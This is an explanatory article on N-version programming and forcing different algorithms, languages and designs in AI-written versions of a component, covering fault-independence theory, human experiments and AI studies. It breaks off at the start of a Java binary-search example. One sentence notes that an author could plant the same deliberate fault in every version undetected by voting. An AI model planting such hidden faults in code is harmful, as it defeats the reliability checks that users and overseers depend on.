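# Forcing different algorithms, languages and designs in AI-written versions of a component

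## What does it mean to force variety between versions of a component?

N-version programming protects a computer system against mistakes in its own software. Several authors each write a program for the same job, the system runs all the programs on every input, and a fixed rule combines their answers into one. If one program is wrong on some input and the others are right, the system still produces the right answer. Forced diversity refines this method by requiring the programs to differ in a stated way, such as in programming language or algorithm (the procedure that leads from input to answer), instead of leaving those differences to chance.

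Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces the idea to an 1834 article by Dionysius Lardner on Charles Babbage's calculating engine. Lardner advised giving the same calculation to separate "computers", who in those days were people, and thought the check "still more decisive if they make their computations by different methods". Avizienis began to turn this into a procedure for software in 1975, at the University of California, Los Angeles. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Airbus later used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 airliners, and that several railways did the same for signalling. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions apart would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers, which helps prevent misunderstood requirements.

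### Versions and where they fail

A component is a part of a larger system with its own well-defined job. Its specification states which inputs it can receive and what output is correct for each. A version is a program written to meet that specification.

One example of a small component is Factovisors, which takes two whole numbers, n and m, and decides whether m divides n!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) took it from an online archive of programming problems for *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*.

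Suppose the first author's version computes n! and then divides by m. Many languages store whole numbers in 64 bits, which is too few for 21!, so this version can fail whenever n is above 20. The second author's version breaks m into its prime factors and checks that n! contains enough of each, without computing n!. It can't overflow in the same way, but it could have a different bug. If it counted only one factor of 2 in the number 4 instead of two, it would wrongly report that 8 does not divide 4!, which is 24.

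The failure region of a version is the set of inputs on which it gives a wrong answer. These two versions have different failure regions. Only the second is wrong for n = 4 and m = 8, and only the first is wrong for n = 25 and m = 23. But if the specification allows m = 0 and neither author thought of it, the first version divides by zero and the second may search forever for factors of zero. This is a coincident failure, in which two versions fail on the same input, and using different algorithms did not prevent it.

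Mapping failure regions requires an oracle, meaning a trusted source of right answers. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, wrote a reference program for this purpose and checked it with 82 tests of its own. Working software teams seldom have such a program. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, describe the lack of automatic oracles as a bottleneck for testing in general. Much of the appeal of comparing versions with one another is that it doesn't require an oracle.

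### What a vote gains, and what one shared mistake costs

The usual way to combine answers is a majority vote, which outputs the answer most versions give. With three versions, at least two must be right. Another common arrangement is the one-out-of-two system, a pair that counts as failing only when both versions fail on the same input. It suits a reactor's protection system, where either version can order a shutdown on its own, but it does not suit every job. Avizienis points out that if two versions give different numbers, the system can detect the disagreement but has no majority to settle it, so it must stop safely or recover by other means.

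How much any of this helps depends on where the failures fall. Take three versions, each of which fails on 1 input in 100. Assume first that their failures are independent, so that one version's failure on an input makes another's no more and no less likely. The vote goes wrong when exactly two versions fail or when all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 300 wrong answers per million inputs, against 10,000 for a single version.

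Now let half of each version's failures come from one mistake that all three contain, and leave the rest independent. On 0.005 of inputs all three versions are wrong together and the vote has no chance. The separate mistakes add roughly 3 × 0.005², or 0.000075. The total is about 0.0051, some 17 times the earlier figure and only half the failure rate of one version alone. The same sums for other arrangements give these results:

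| Arrangement | Failures per million inputs, all independent | Failures per million inputs, half of them shared |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One-out-of-two system | 100 | 5,025 |
| Majority of three | 298 | 5,075 |
| Majority of five | 10 | 5,001 |

The last column hardly changes. When every version contains the same mistake, adding versions removes only the failures they don't share, which were not the main problem.

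The calculations assume that the vote fails whenever most versions are wrong. If the outputs are numbers, the wrong versions might give different answers, leaving no majority, which would at least raise an alarm. For a component with a yes-or-no answer, like Factovisors, two wrong answers always agree.

Separately written versions are unlikely to fail fully independently in practice, because some inputs are hard for everybody. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programs written by people working separately failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

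### What changed when models began to write the versions

For most of its history, the obstacle to N-version programming was cost. *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a June 2026 post on the blog The Shape of Code, gives the rule of thumb that N versions cost around N times as much as one. Littlewood and colleagues break the cost down further. The requirements need writing only once, though with more care because an ambiguity will make the versions disagree, and testing versions against each other may save some checking. But each version adds the full cost of coding, and coordinating several teams costs extra.

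Language models have removed most of that expense. Almeida and colleagues requested 100 programs for each combination of model, language and setting, or up to 2,000 per model.

Separate human teams were expensive, but their members brought different training and habits to each version. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) write in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* that AI generation removes the independence of teams and instead lets developers vary the model, language and prompt. One model may write every version. Even different models may have been trained on much the same code, and Ron and colleagues list shared training data and overlapping model ancestry among the confounders of their own experiment.

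A 1994 guide to analysing reactor protection systems from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, mentions a suggestion that a single team might get enough diversity by deliberately writing different designs to one specification. The guide adds that most of the reported experience was with independent teams. A model that receives three different instructions is like the single team, so the earlier findings about separate teams do not necessarily apply to it.

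### What an instruction can force

Avizienis listed what a specification may require to differ between versions: the people and their training, the algorithms and data structures, the development methods, the languages, the programming tools, and the testing methods. When AI models write the versions, choosing different models takes the place of choosing people with different training. A prompt can specify four other kinds of difference, and anyone can check the finished code for them. For the factorial component, the instructions might read as follows.

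| What to force | What then differs | Sample instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The procedure from input to answer | "Do not compute n!. Factor m and check that n! contains each prime often enough." |
| Programming language | The notation, and with it the compiler, the libraries and the built-in kinds of number | "Write the program in Python, using only the standard library." |
| Data structure | The form in which the program holds its intermediate results | "Keep the factors of m in a hash table from each prime to its exponent." |
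| Division into parts | Which functions exist and what passes between them | "Write the factoring and the counting as two functions that share no variables." |

The four are not fully separate. Python's whole numbers grow as large as they need to, so switching languages could fix the overflow in the first version without changing the algorithm. Changing the algorithm can also change the data structure. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) gives an example of two human solutions to the same contest problem. One simulates the process step by step and stores it in an array. The other encodes the state as the bits of a number and precomputes the effect of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps in a two-dimensional table. *DivAlgo* grades the difference between such solutions as strong if the overall approach changes, medium if only the technique within that approach changes, and weak if only the data structure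 changes.

An instruction can also require a new version to differ without specifying how. One strategy that Jangra and Muresan tested asks the model for a valid solution unlike those it has already produced.

Forcing variety can also introduce shared errors. Avizienis wanted the common specification to state what the component must do and leave out hints about how, because such hints make the versions more alike. A required algorithm is such a hint, even if each version gets a different one. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, warn that whoever prescribes the algorithms becomes one more common influence on all the versions. A person who misreads the problem while drafting the instructions can pass the misreading to every version.

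### What merely varies

Models also produce different programs without being asked to, mainly because of sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities.

Temperature is a number that adjusts the random draw of each token. The software divides every token's score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities (*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, 2026). Suppose a model about to begin a loop has, at temperature 1, an 80% chance of writing "for" and a 20% chance of writing "while". At temperature 0.5 the chances become 94% and 6%, and at temperature 2 they become 67% and 33%. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely and raises the risk of incoherent output, but it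 doesn't change the ranking of the candidates. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) notes that temperature doesn't change the model's knowledge, only how widely the sampling explores it. Almeida and colleagues used five temperatures, from 0.5 to 1.5, as one source of variety. Some commercial services did not offer a temperature setting.

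Wording is the other source of unplanned variety. Two prompts may describe the same task in different words or include irrelevant details. Jangra and Muresan cite an experiment by Narula and colleagues in which a persona, a project codename or a colour theme in the prompt could substantially shift the kinds of algorithm that models used. So unforced variation may extend beyond variable names to the algorithm itself. But nobody directs this variation, and a person who wants two different algorithms cannot rely on changing a codename to get them.

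### Different text or different failures

Littlewood and Strigini noticed that engineers often spoke of "diversity" without saying whether they meant the decision to diversify or its result. They separated the steps from one to the other. The decision makes the versions' authors work differently. This presumably makes the programs look different and, with luck, gives them different defects. The hope is that the programs then fail on different inputs, and only this last step makes a vote more reliable.

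Any step in this chain can fail. A Python version and a Rust version of the factorial component may have hardly a line in common and both fail at m = 0. Conversely, Littlewood and Strigini imagine two teams that misunderstand in the same way when a loop should stop, but one team has also written an extra condition that ends the loop correctly on most inputs. Despite the shared misconception, the two versions seldom fail on the same inputs. How different two programs look is therefore weak evidence about whether they fail on the same inputs.

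Telling a model to use another algorithm, language, data structure or internal design may change only the text of a component and not its failure region, the set of inputs on which it fails. To find out, a researcher has to run the versions against an oracle and compare the inputs on which each one fails.

The experiments on this question study accidental mistakes, where an author tries to meet the specification and fails. Deliberate faults are a separate problem. An author could plant the same fault in every version, whatever the language or algorithm, and a low rate of accidental coincident failures would not be evidence that the versions are free of such a fault.

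## Why might versions built in different ways fail on different inputs?

Two mathematical theories from the 1980s describe how often separately written versions should fail together. Both start from the fact that some inputs are harder to program for than others. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of flight-control software, where landing in severe wind shear (an abrupt change in the wind over a short distance) is harder to get right than level flight in calm air. If one version fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

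### Two versions from one method

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) turned this intuition into a formula. Its difficulty function, d(x), is the proportion of programs that fail on input x, out of all the programs that people working in one particular way might write for a specification. It depends on the input and on the method, meaning everything that shapes how a version is produced. For an AI-written version, the method includes the model, the prompt and the temperature.

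Now pick two programs at random from this population, so that the choice of one has no influence on the choice of the other. On any given input x, each fails with probability d(x) and both fail with probability d(x)². For that one input, the failures are independent. But a system in use receives many different inputs, and the overall chance of a coincident failure is the average of d(x)² over all of them, counting each input in proportion to how often it occurs:

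P(both fail) = mean of d² = (mean of d)² + variance of d

The mean of d is the probability that a single version fails, so the first term is what independence would give. The variance is the average squared distance between d and its mean, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications. Keeping the authors apart therefore doesn't make their versions fail independently, though it does prevent the authors from adding further similarities by talking to each other.

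Suppose two coins each show tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin shows tails half the time overall. Both show tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give, because the coins are always under the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

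Variance in difficulty between inputs can matter even when every input is fairly easy. In one population that Eckhardt and Lee made up for illustration, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. A single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. With the assumed difficulties, reaching that rate takes seventeen versions.

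Inputs that more than half of the programs fail on are a worse problem, because adding versions makes the vote less reliable on them. If d(x) is 0.6, one version fails on x 60% of the time, a majority of three versions fails 65% of the time, and a majority of five fails 68% of the time.

### Two versions from different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each version come from its own method. Method A might require one algorithm or language and method B another, so each has its own difficulty function:

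P(both fail) = mean of (dA × dB) = (mean of dA) × (mean of dB) + covariance of dA and dB

The covariance is positive if inputs that are harder than average under method A tend to be harder than average under method B. If they tend to be easier than average under B, the covariance is negative, so the pair fails together less often than two independent versions would. If the two methods are the same, the covariance becomes the variance of d and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

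Forced diversity can in principle make versions fail together less often than if their failures were independent, which separate work with a single method cannot do on average. Littlewood and colleagues report a positive correlation for the Knight and Leveson programs and a negative one for an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they describe as rather contrived. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

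### An example with ten classes of input

Suppose the inputs to a component fall into ten equally likely classes, and all inputs within a class are equally hard. The two methods have these difficulty functions:

| Input class | Probability that a version from method A fails | Probability that a version from method B fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 to 10 | 0 | 0 |

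Averaged over the ten classes, each method fails on 0.01 of inputs. The chances of a coincident failure are:

- **Independent failures:** 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001
- **A with A:** (0.06² + 0.04²) / 10 = 0.00052
- **A with B:** (0.06 × 0.06) / 10 = 0.00036

Replacing one A version with a B version cuts coincident failures by about 30%. This gain comes entirely from class 2, where B never fails. Class 1 contributes 0.00036 to the probability of coincident failure in both pairs. Any partner with a difficulty of 0.06 on class 1 would contribute at least as much, however different its code and however reliable it is elsewhere. Once an A version has failed on an input, a second A version fails on it with probability 5.2% and a B version with probability 3.6%, compared with 1% when nothing is known about the input.

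To fail together with A less often than independent versions would, a partner has to do much better on class 1. A method that fails with probability 0.01 on class 1 and 0.09 on class 3 is no more reliable than B overall, and two versions of it would fail together on 0.00082 of inputs, which is worse than two A versions. But a version of it paired with an A version would fail together on only 0.00006. If the partner's average failure rate stays at 0.01 and it never fails on class 2, it matches independence when its failure probability on class 1 is about 0.017. In this example, an instruction has to move failures away from the inputs that are already hard for the other version, but it doesn't need to make the versions more reliable overall.

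### When is a mixed pair better?

Write AA, BB and AB for the chance of a coincident failure in each kind of pair. Salako gives a short proof, in a 2012 thesis, that the mixed pair is never worse than the average of the two same-method pairs. A square cannot be negative, so:

0 ≤ mean of (dA − dB)² = AA + BB − 2AB

AB ≤ (AA + BB) / 2

If someone has no reason to think that AA is better than BB or the reverse, mixing the methods is therefore the sensible choice. The gain is half the mean squared difference between the difficulty functions. In the ten-class example, it is 0.00016, the difference between 0.00052 and 0.00036.

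But the average of the two may be a poor standard if one method is much better. Salako points out that if A is at least as reliable as B on every input, a pair of A versions is at least as reliable as a mixed pair. Suppose method B fails with probability 0.06 on class 1, 0.12 on class 2, and never on other inputs. The mixed pair then fails on 0.00084 of inputs, which is more than two A versions would.

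An instruction that rules out a good way of writing the program can easily lead to new errors. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a ban on pointers, which are variables that hold the memory address of other data. The ban makes pointer mistakes impossible, but it can make other parts of the program more complicated and so more prone to error. If only one of two versions is written under the ban, the ban helps the pair only if the new errors affect different inputs from the pointer errors in the other version.

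The proof covers one-out-of-two systems, which fail only if both versions fail. For larger systems where one correct version is enough, Littlewood and Miller found that, other things being equal, it is best to spread the versions as evenly as possible across the methods. With five versions and three methods (A, B and C), AABBC is better than AAABC.

They found no equally simple rule for a majority of three, where mixing methods can increase failures. Suppose method P always fails on input classes 1 and 2, method Q on classes 2 and 3, and method R on classes 1 and 3. Three P versions produce a wrong majority on 20% of inputs. One version from each method produces a wrong majority on 30%, because two of the three are wrong in every class. A mixed trio can be worse than the average of the three same-method trios only if there are inputs on which more than half of the versions fail, averaged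 over the three methods, so this can't happen if every input is fairly easy for all three.

### Which mistakes can an instruction move?

The formulas take the difficulty functions as given, so guessing whether a particular instruction will change them requires looking at where mistakes come from. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish mistakes in the overall design, including the specification and the algorithm, from mistakes in the detailed coding and from defects in the compiler, operating system or processor. The table below applies a similar division to Factovisors, the component that decides whether m divides n!. The entries are expectations based on the cause of each mistake, and only a test could confirm them.

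| Cause | Example | After a change of algorithm | After a change of language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread specification | The author believes that 0! is 0, when it is 1, and adds a special case for it | Remains | Remains |
| Special case of one algorithm | The program counts one factor of 2 in the number 4 instead of two | Should disappear | Remains |
| Feature of the language | The product overflows a 64-bit whole number | Disappears if the new algorithm avoids large products | Disappears if the new language has unlimited whole numbers |
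| Defect in the compiler or a library | A library function for division gives a wrong remainder | Disappears only if the new program doesn't use that function | May disappear, unless both languages rely on the same library |

A misread specification raises both dA and dB on the same inputs, which increases their covariance, as in class 1 of the example. A mistake in a special case of one algorithm raises only one of the two functions, as in classes 2 and 3.

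Mistakes that most authors make are the strongest reason to force diversity. Littlewood and Strigini consider a mistake that 90% of versions contain. If two versions are written separately using the same method, both contain the mistake in 81% of pairs. If a second method cut the chance of the mistake to 10%, both versions would contain it in only 9% of pairs with one version from each method. Requiring a different algorithm or language is unlikely to reduce the chance that much if the mistake comes from misreading the specification.

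The more hopeful entries in the table are also open to doubt. A new algorithm has its own special cases, but these may occur on the same inputs as the old algorithm's, such as zero or an empty list. Littlewood and Strigini expect little from pairing similar languages. Using both C and Pascal might protect against slips that are common in only one of them, such as writing `=` (assign) instead of `==` (compare) in C. They expect more from languages that encourage a different way of seeing the problem.

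The more the difficulty comes from the problem itself, the less forced diversity can help. Littlewood and Strigini describe two extreme positions. In the first, good developers catch the minor errors, so the remaining mistakes come from the problem, and changing the method changes only how the task looks. In the second, difficulty comes from the combination of problem, method and author, so a new method can change what is difficult.

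They place the truth somewhere in between and give evidence against the first extreme. Tic-tac-toe is much easier for people than a mathematically identical game in which players pick numbers from a set of nine and try to get three that add up to 15. Minor coding errors also survive into important systems. The large AT&T telephone outage of 1990 began with a "break" statement inside an "if" inside a "switch", an error that is impossible in a language without that construction. The evidence about games concerns people, however, and doesn't establish that restating a task changes a language model's mistakes in the same way.

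### What do the formulas assume, and what can't they predict?

Both formulas require that the choice of one version does not influence the choice of the other. Salako describes the human equivalent as perfectly isolated teams, with no direct or indirect communication. Two programs that a language model writes in separate sessions, from fixed prompts, fit this assumption rather well. Shared training data does not violate it, because the difficulty functions already include the effects of training. Those effects may make dA and dB very similar, which would increase the covariance and so the probability that both versions fail on the same input.

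Some ways of asking for variety violate the assumption that versions are chosen independently. If the prompt includes the model's earlier solutions and asks for a different one, the new version depends on the old ones. That may be better or worse than independent choice, but the product dA(x) × dB(x) no longer gives the chance that both fail on x.

The results are also averages over all the pairs the methods could produce, and a particular pair may be far from the average. Suppose that in the ten-class example each version either fails on a whole class or handles the whole class correctly. Then more than 99% of AA pairs never fail together, while about 1 in 200 fail together on at least a tenth of all inputs. The average of 0.00052 is correct but describes neither group, so someone who has already chosen two versions would need to test that pair to find out how often it fails together.

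The formulas also don't give the difficulty functions for a new task. Littlewood and colleagues thought in 2001 that developers were unlikely ever to estimate these in practice, because doing so would take a large number of separately written programs. Language models have made such programs easy to produce, and Almeida and colleagues use both theories to analyse their large collections of AI-written code. But each estimate applies to one task, one model and one prompt, and requires an oracle. Even a sample of 100 programs may not reveal a rare mistake. If 1% of versions fail on some input, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 will.

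The theories describe versions at a single moment. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends them to versions that are being debugged, and examines how testing can make each version more reliable while making the versions less diverse. Coding agents also debug their programs by running and correcting them. If two agents use the same tests, both can fix the mistakes those tests reveal, but neither gets a warning about inputs the tests leave out.

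## What happened when human programmers were made to work differently?

The best-known experiment with human programmers required only that they work separately. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program in Pascal. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other.

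Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Every student got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all the programs. Knight and Leveson then ran the finished versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with a reference program's. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

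Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Studying at different universities didn't prevent shared failures either. Version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on all 323 inputs that version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on.

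### The same mistake, and different mistakes on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. One concerned a check for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the two programs used different algorithms around it. But the first version failed on all 37 of the inputs that made the second fail, so a pair of these versions would still have failed on all 37.

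Another shared mistake did much less damage. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their versions. Knight and Leveson report that it made two or more versions fail on the same input only eight times.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found apparently unrelated errors that made different versions fail on the same inputs. They attributed this to special inputs that cause trouble in several parts of a solution, so two programmers can make mistakes in different places and their versions can still fail together. They concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent this.

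The 1986 result angered some supporters of N-version programming. Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work. The experiment did not test forced diversity, since all the programmers wrote in Pascal and none were told which algorithm to use.

### Six languages for one flight-control program

In a study published in 1988, Algirdas Avizienis, Michael Lyu and Werner Schütz had six teams write the same flight-control software in six different languages: Ada, C, Modula-2, Pascal, Prolog and T. Some of these languages differ greatly. A Prolog programmer states facts and rules, and the system searches for an answer that satisfies them. T is a dialect of Lisp, whose programs consist largely of functions applied to lists. The other four are more alike, and in each the programmer spells out the steps in order.

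*The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Van der Meulen, 2008) reproduces Peter Bishop's overview of nine such experiments, including this one and several on reactor shutdown software. Bishop noted that highly structured languages with strict rules about data types, such as Ada and Modula-2, seemed to lead to fewer faults. But the choice of language seemed largely unrelated to how often versions shared faults in the design or in the interpretation of the specification. A stricter language may therefore improve each version without removing the shared mistakes that voting between versions can't catch.

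The evidence on the effect of programming language is thin. With one team per language, nobody can tell whether the Ada program differed from the C program because of the language or the team. Van der Meulen points out that these experiments had too few versions to give statistically meaningful results about language. Separating the two effects would require many programs in each language.

### Thousands of programs from a contest site

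Van der Meulen and Revilla (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Choice of Programming Language as a Diversity Seeking Decision*, took programs in C, C++ and Pascal from the UVa Online Judge. On this website, run from the University of Valladolid, anyone could submit a solution to a programming problem and find out whether it was correct. The programs were solutions to three problems. The first is Factovisors, the factorial component. The second, 3n+1, is to find the longest sequence that a simple rule produces from any starting number in a given range. The third concerns a formula that often produces prime numbers.

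The researchers used only each author's first submission and ran it on 2,500 or 3,240 inputs, depending on the problem. They then sorted the programs into pools by language. To imitate testing, they removed the least reliable programs from each pool until the pool's average probability of failure on demand reached a chosen level. This probability is the chance that a version fails on an input drawn from those it will receive in use. The gain from a pair is the failure probability of a single version divided by that of a one-out-of-two system. If single versions fail on 1 input in 1,000 and pairs on 1 in 50,000, the gain is 50.

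The results depended on how reliable the programs were:

- **More than about 3% of inputs failed:** Programs failed almost independently, and the choice of language made no difference.
- **Less than 1% of inputs failed:** Programs increasingly failed together, and the gain levelled off at between 10 and 100.

In the more reliable pools, pairing Pascal with C or C++ almost always did at least as well as any other pairing, and better than pairing C with C++. This fits the expectation that similar languages offer little protection, since C++ grew out of C and shares most of its basic notation.

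For 3n+1, van der Meulen and Revilla traced the advantage to loops that count from m to n, in which C and C++ programmers made many mistakes and Pascal programmers almost none. In Pascal, such a loop is written `for i := m to n`. In C it is `for (i=m; i<=n; i++)`, where the programmer has to supply the starting value, the stopping condition and the step. The advantage disappeared in the most reliable pools, where the remaining programs in all three languages behaved roughly the same way.

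The gain from mixing Pascal with C or C++ was larger for Factovisors. In the most reliable pools it grew towards infinity, because the last faulty Pascal programs failed on different inputs from the last faulty C and C++ programs. However, only 71 authors had submitted a Pascal solution. Of these, 42 got it right the first time and 9 wrote programs that failed on every input, which leaves 20 programs that failed on only some inputs, and even fewer once the worst are removed. Van der Meulen and Revilla warned that the effect could be an artefact of how they built the pools, and didn't consider their evidence strong enough for a definite conclusion about language.

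The contestants also chose their own languages, so Pascal programmers may have differed from C programmers in age, schooling or experience. Part of the apparent effect of language could be due to those differences, and collecting more programs would not solve this problem.

### What larger samples added

Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, extended the analysis to 36,123 programs for one specification. For reliable programs, a pair was on average about 100 times less likely to fail than a single version. Mixing C, C++ and Pascal improved on this only slightly, so most of the gain came from having a second author. Van der Meulen's thesis of the same year also covers many other problems from the site.

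The thesis also reports that 8,069 incorrect first submissions for 3n+1, a simple problem, fell into 1,012 groups, each with different behaviour. Only a few of these groups were common, and a few bugs largely determined which inputs were difficult. An instruction will therefore make coincident failures much rarer only if it prevents one of those common bugs in one of the versions.

*An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'* (Popov, Stankovic and Strigini, 2012) selected pairs of programs for differences in structure as well as language. Reading thousands of programs to judge their structure would have been impractical, so the study used two standard measures of code as a stand-in, as Almeida and colleagues explain. Halstead volume measures a program's size from the number and variety of its operators and operands (the symbols for operations and the values they act on).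 Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through the program, and every "if" and every loop adds to the count.

Some combinations of forced differences did much better than pairs of programs written without them. But the gains varied a lot between kinds of forcing and between problems, so an instruction that helps with one component may do little for another. Popov and colleagues rejected any simple rule such as "the more diversity the better".

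The two measures are also only a rough stand-in for structure. Two versions of the factorial component could use different algorithms but have the same number of branches, or use the same algorithm but differ in size because one programmer wrote longer code. Van der Meulen found that the average values of both measures rise almost in step with the number of lines, so choosing pairs that differ on them may largely mean pairing short programs with long ones. He also found that neither measure correlated with reliability among programs for the same problem. The measures could still be related to *where* a program fails, but the 2012 study can't show what would happen if programmers had to use different algorithms.

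### Dependent versions can still pay

Les Hatton's 1997 article "N-Version Design Versus One Good Version" compared several ordinary versions of a program with one very good version. A buyer choosing between them needs to know which option fails less often for the money. Assuming that versions fail independently makes the calculations easier, but the choice doesn't require it. Hatton argued that several versions can be the better option even if they often fail together, because it is hard to make a single program reliable enough to match them.

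Knight and Leveson's own data support him. The averages below cover all possible pairs and trios of their 27 versions and come from their published failure counts. A majority vote counts as lost whenever two versions are wrong.

| Arrangement | Failures per million inputs if versions failed independently | Failures per million inputs in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 702 | 702 |
| One-out-of-two system | 0.4 | 13 |
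| Majority of three | 1.1 | 37 |

A vote among three versions fails more than 30 times as often as it would if the versions failed independently, but is still about 19 times as reliable as an average single version. Van der Meulen cites a later analysis in which Knight and Leveson put the gain in reliability at 20 to 50 times.

Comparing the vote with an average version somewhat overstates its benefit. One bad program, version 22, produced half of all the failures, and much of the vote's benefit comes from outvoting it. Eight of the 27 versions were more reliable on their own than the average trio. But all 27 had passed their 200 tests, so someone choosing a version could not have known which eight to pick. Hatton's argument is strongest in this situation, where good versions exist but are hard to identify.

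Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), gave the most favourable figures. In 2002, 34 teams of four students in Hong Kong each wrote a navigation program in C that estimates the acceleration of an aircraft or spacecraft from eight sensors, some of which may be broken. On 100,000 random inputs, 30 of the 34 versions never failed. There were 57 coincident failures, each involving two versions. One of the two was always version 34, a poor program whose team had typed in some intermediate results by hand to suit a particular test.

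In a 1985 experiment sponsored by NASA, 20 teams wrote programs for the same task in Pascal. Those versions failed together far more often than the Hong Kong ones, on over 21,000 of about 920,000 inputs. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which describes a test of twenty such programs, reports that under 12% of their 61 faults were correlated. Only two of the seven shared faults were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. The Hong Kong teams worked from a corrected specification, which Cai and colleagues give as one reason for their better results, along with better training and a more orderly procedure. Neither experiment forced a difference in language or algorithm, so a clearer specification may have reduced shared failures more than forcing usually did elsewhere.

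Cai and colleagues estimate that three versions are 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as one, but this is too high for a majority vote. They multiply the gain for a pair, 90 to 2,000, by 11 because they divide the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 possible trios instead of the 561 possible pairs. But each pair belongs to 32 trios, and two wrong versions are enough to make the vote fail in all of them. When each coincident failure is counted in all 32 trios, a majority of three fails three times as often as a one-out-of-two system, much as in the table above. This lowers the estimate to roughly 30 to 650, which overlaps with the 80 to 330 they give for the NASA programs.

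### Separately written programs in use

Student programs of a few hundred or a few thousand lines are small compared with most software people rely on. Van der Meulen describes research by Ilir Gashi on four large database products written by different organisations. Gashi took a sample of reported bugs and checked whether each also affected the other products. Very few affected more than one, and none caused failures in more than two. These results don't give the probability that two databases will fail together, because reported bugs are not a random sample of failures.

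Ethereum, a public network whose computers keep copies of one shared ledger, depends on separately written programs. Each computer runs a "client", and several teams write clients to the same specification. Geth is written in Go, Nethermind in C# and Besu in Java. On 21 January 2024, a bug stopped Nethermind from processing valid blocks of transactions. Roughly 8% of validators, the participants who vote on new blocks, dropped out until their operators installed a fix. Geth and Besu didn't have the bug, and the network kept running.

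This worked partly because the bug was in a client that only a minority of validators used. Ethereum treats a block as final only after validators with two-thirds of the staked money agree on it, and most validators at the time used Geth. The same bug in Geth would have prevented that agreement, however many other clients existed. The incident doesn't show that using different programming languages helped, since the clients also had different authors and designs.

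### What carries over to AI authors?

The reasons why people's programs failed on the same inputs seem likely to apply to models too. Tockey (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, argues that models can be expected to reproduce the common mistakes Brilliant and colleagues found, because models learn from human code that presumably still contains them. Ron and colleagues did find substantial coincident failure when they gave the 1986 task to coding agents. Tockey also blames the 1986 mistakes on boundary cases that the specification left out, but Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults came from a flaw in the specification. A clearer specification could help every version if the problem is ambiguity, but not if the programmers or models misunderstand geometry or rounding.

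The measured gains from changing language are harder to carry over to AI-written versions. Pascal helped with 3n+1 because people make slips in C loops. A model that rarely makes those slips would gain little from Pascal, and it may make other mistakes in a language where it was trained on less code. Almeida and colleagues have since run AI-written programs on some of the same contest problems, which allows a direct comparison with the human-written ones.

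In the human studies, the six teams that used six languages also differed in other ways, as did the contestants who chose their own language, so the effect of language was hard to isolate. A researcher can ask one model for a hundred programs in each language, keep the rest of the prompt unchanged, and attribute any difference in failure regions to the language. The contest results suggest using programs that are already fairly reliable. The choice of language made no difference among programs that failed on more than about 3% of inputs, so a test on weak programs could miss a benefit that appears only in good ones.

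## How can a different program be told from a reworded one?

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that can't contain the value, and repeating. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described a bug in the binary search he had written for Java's standard library, where it went unnoticed for about nine years. Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* had the same bug, in a program that Bentley had both proved correct and tested. A loop version looks like this:

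```java
int find(int[] a, int key) {
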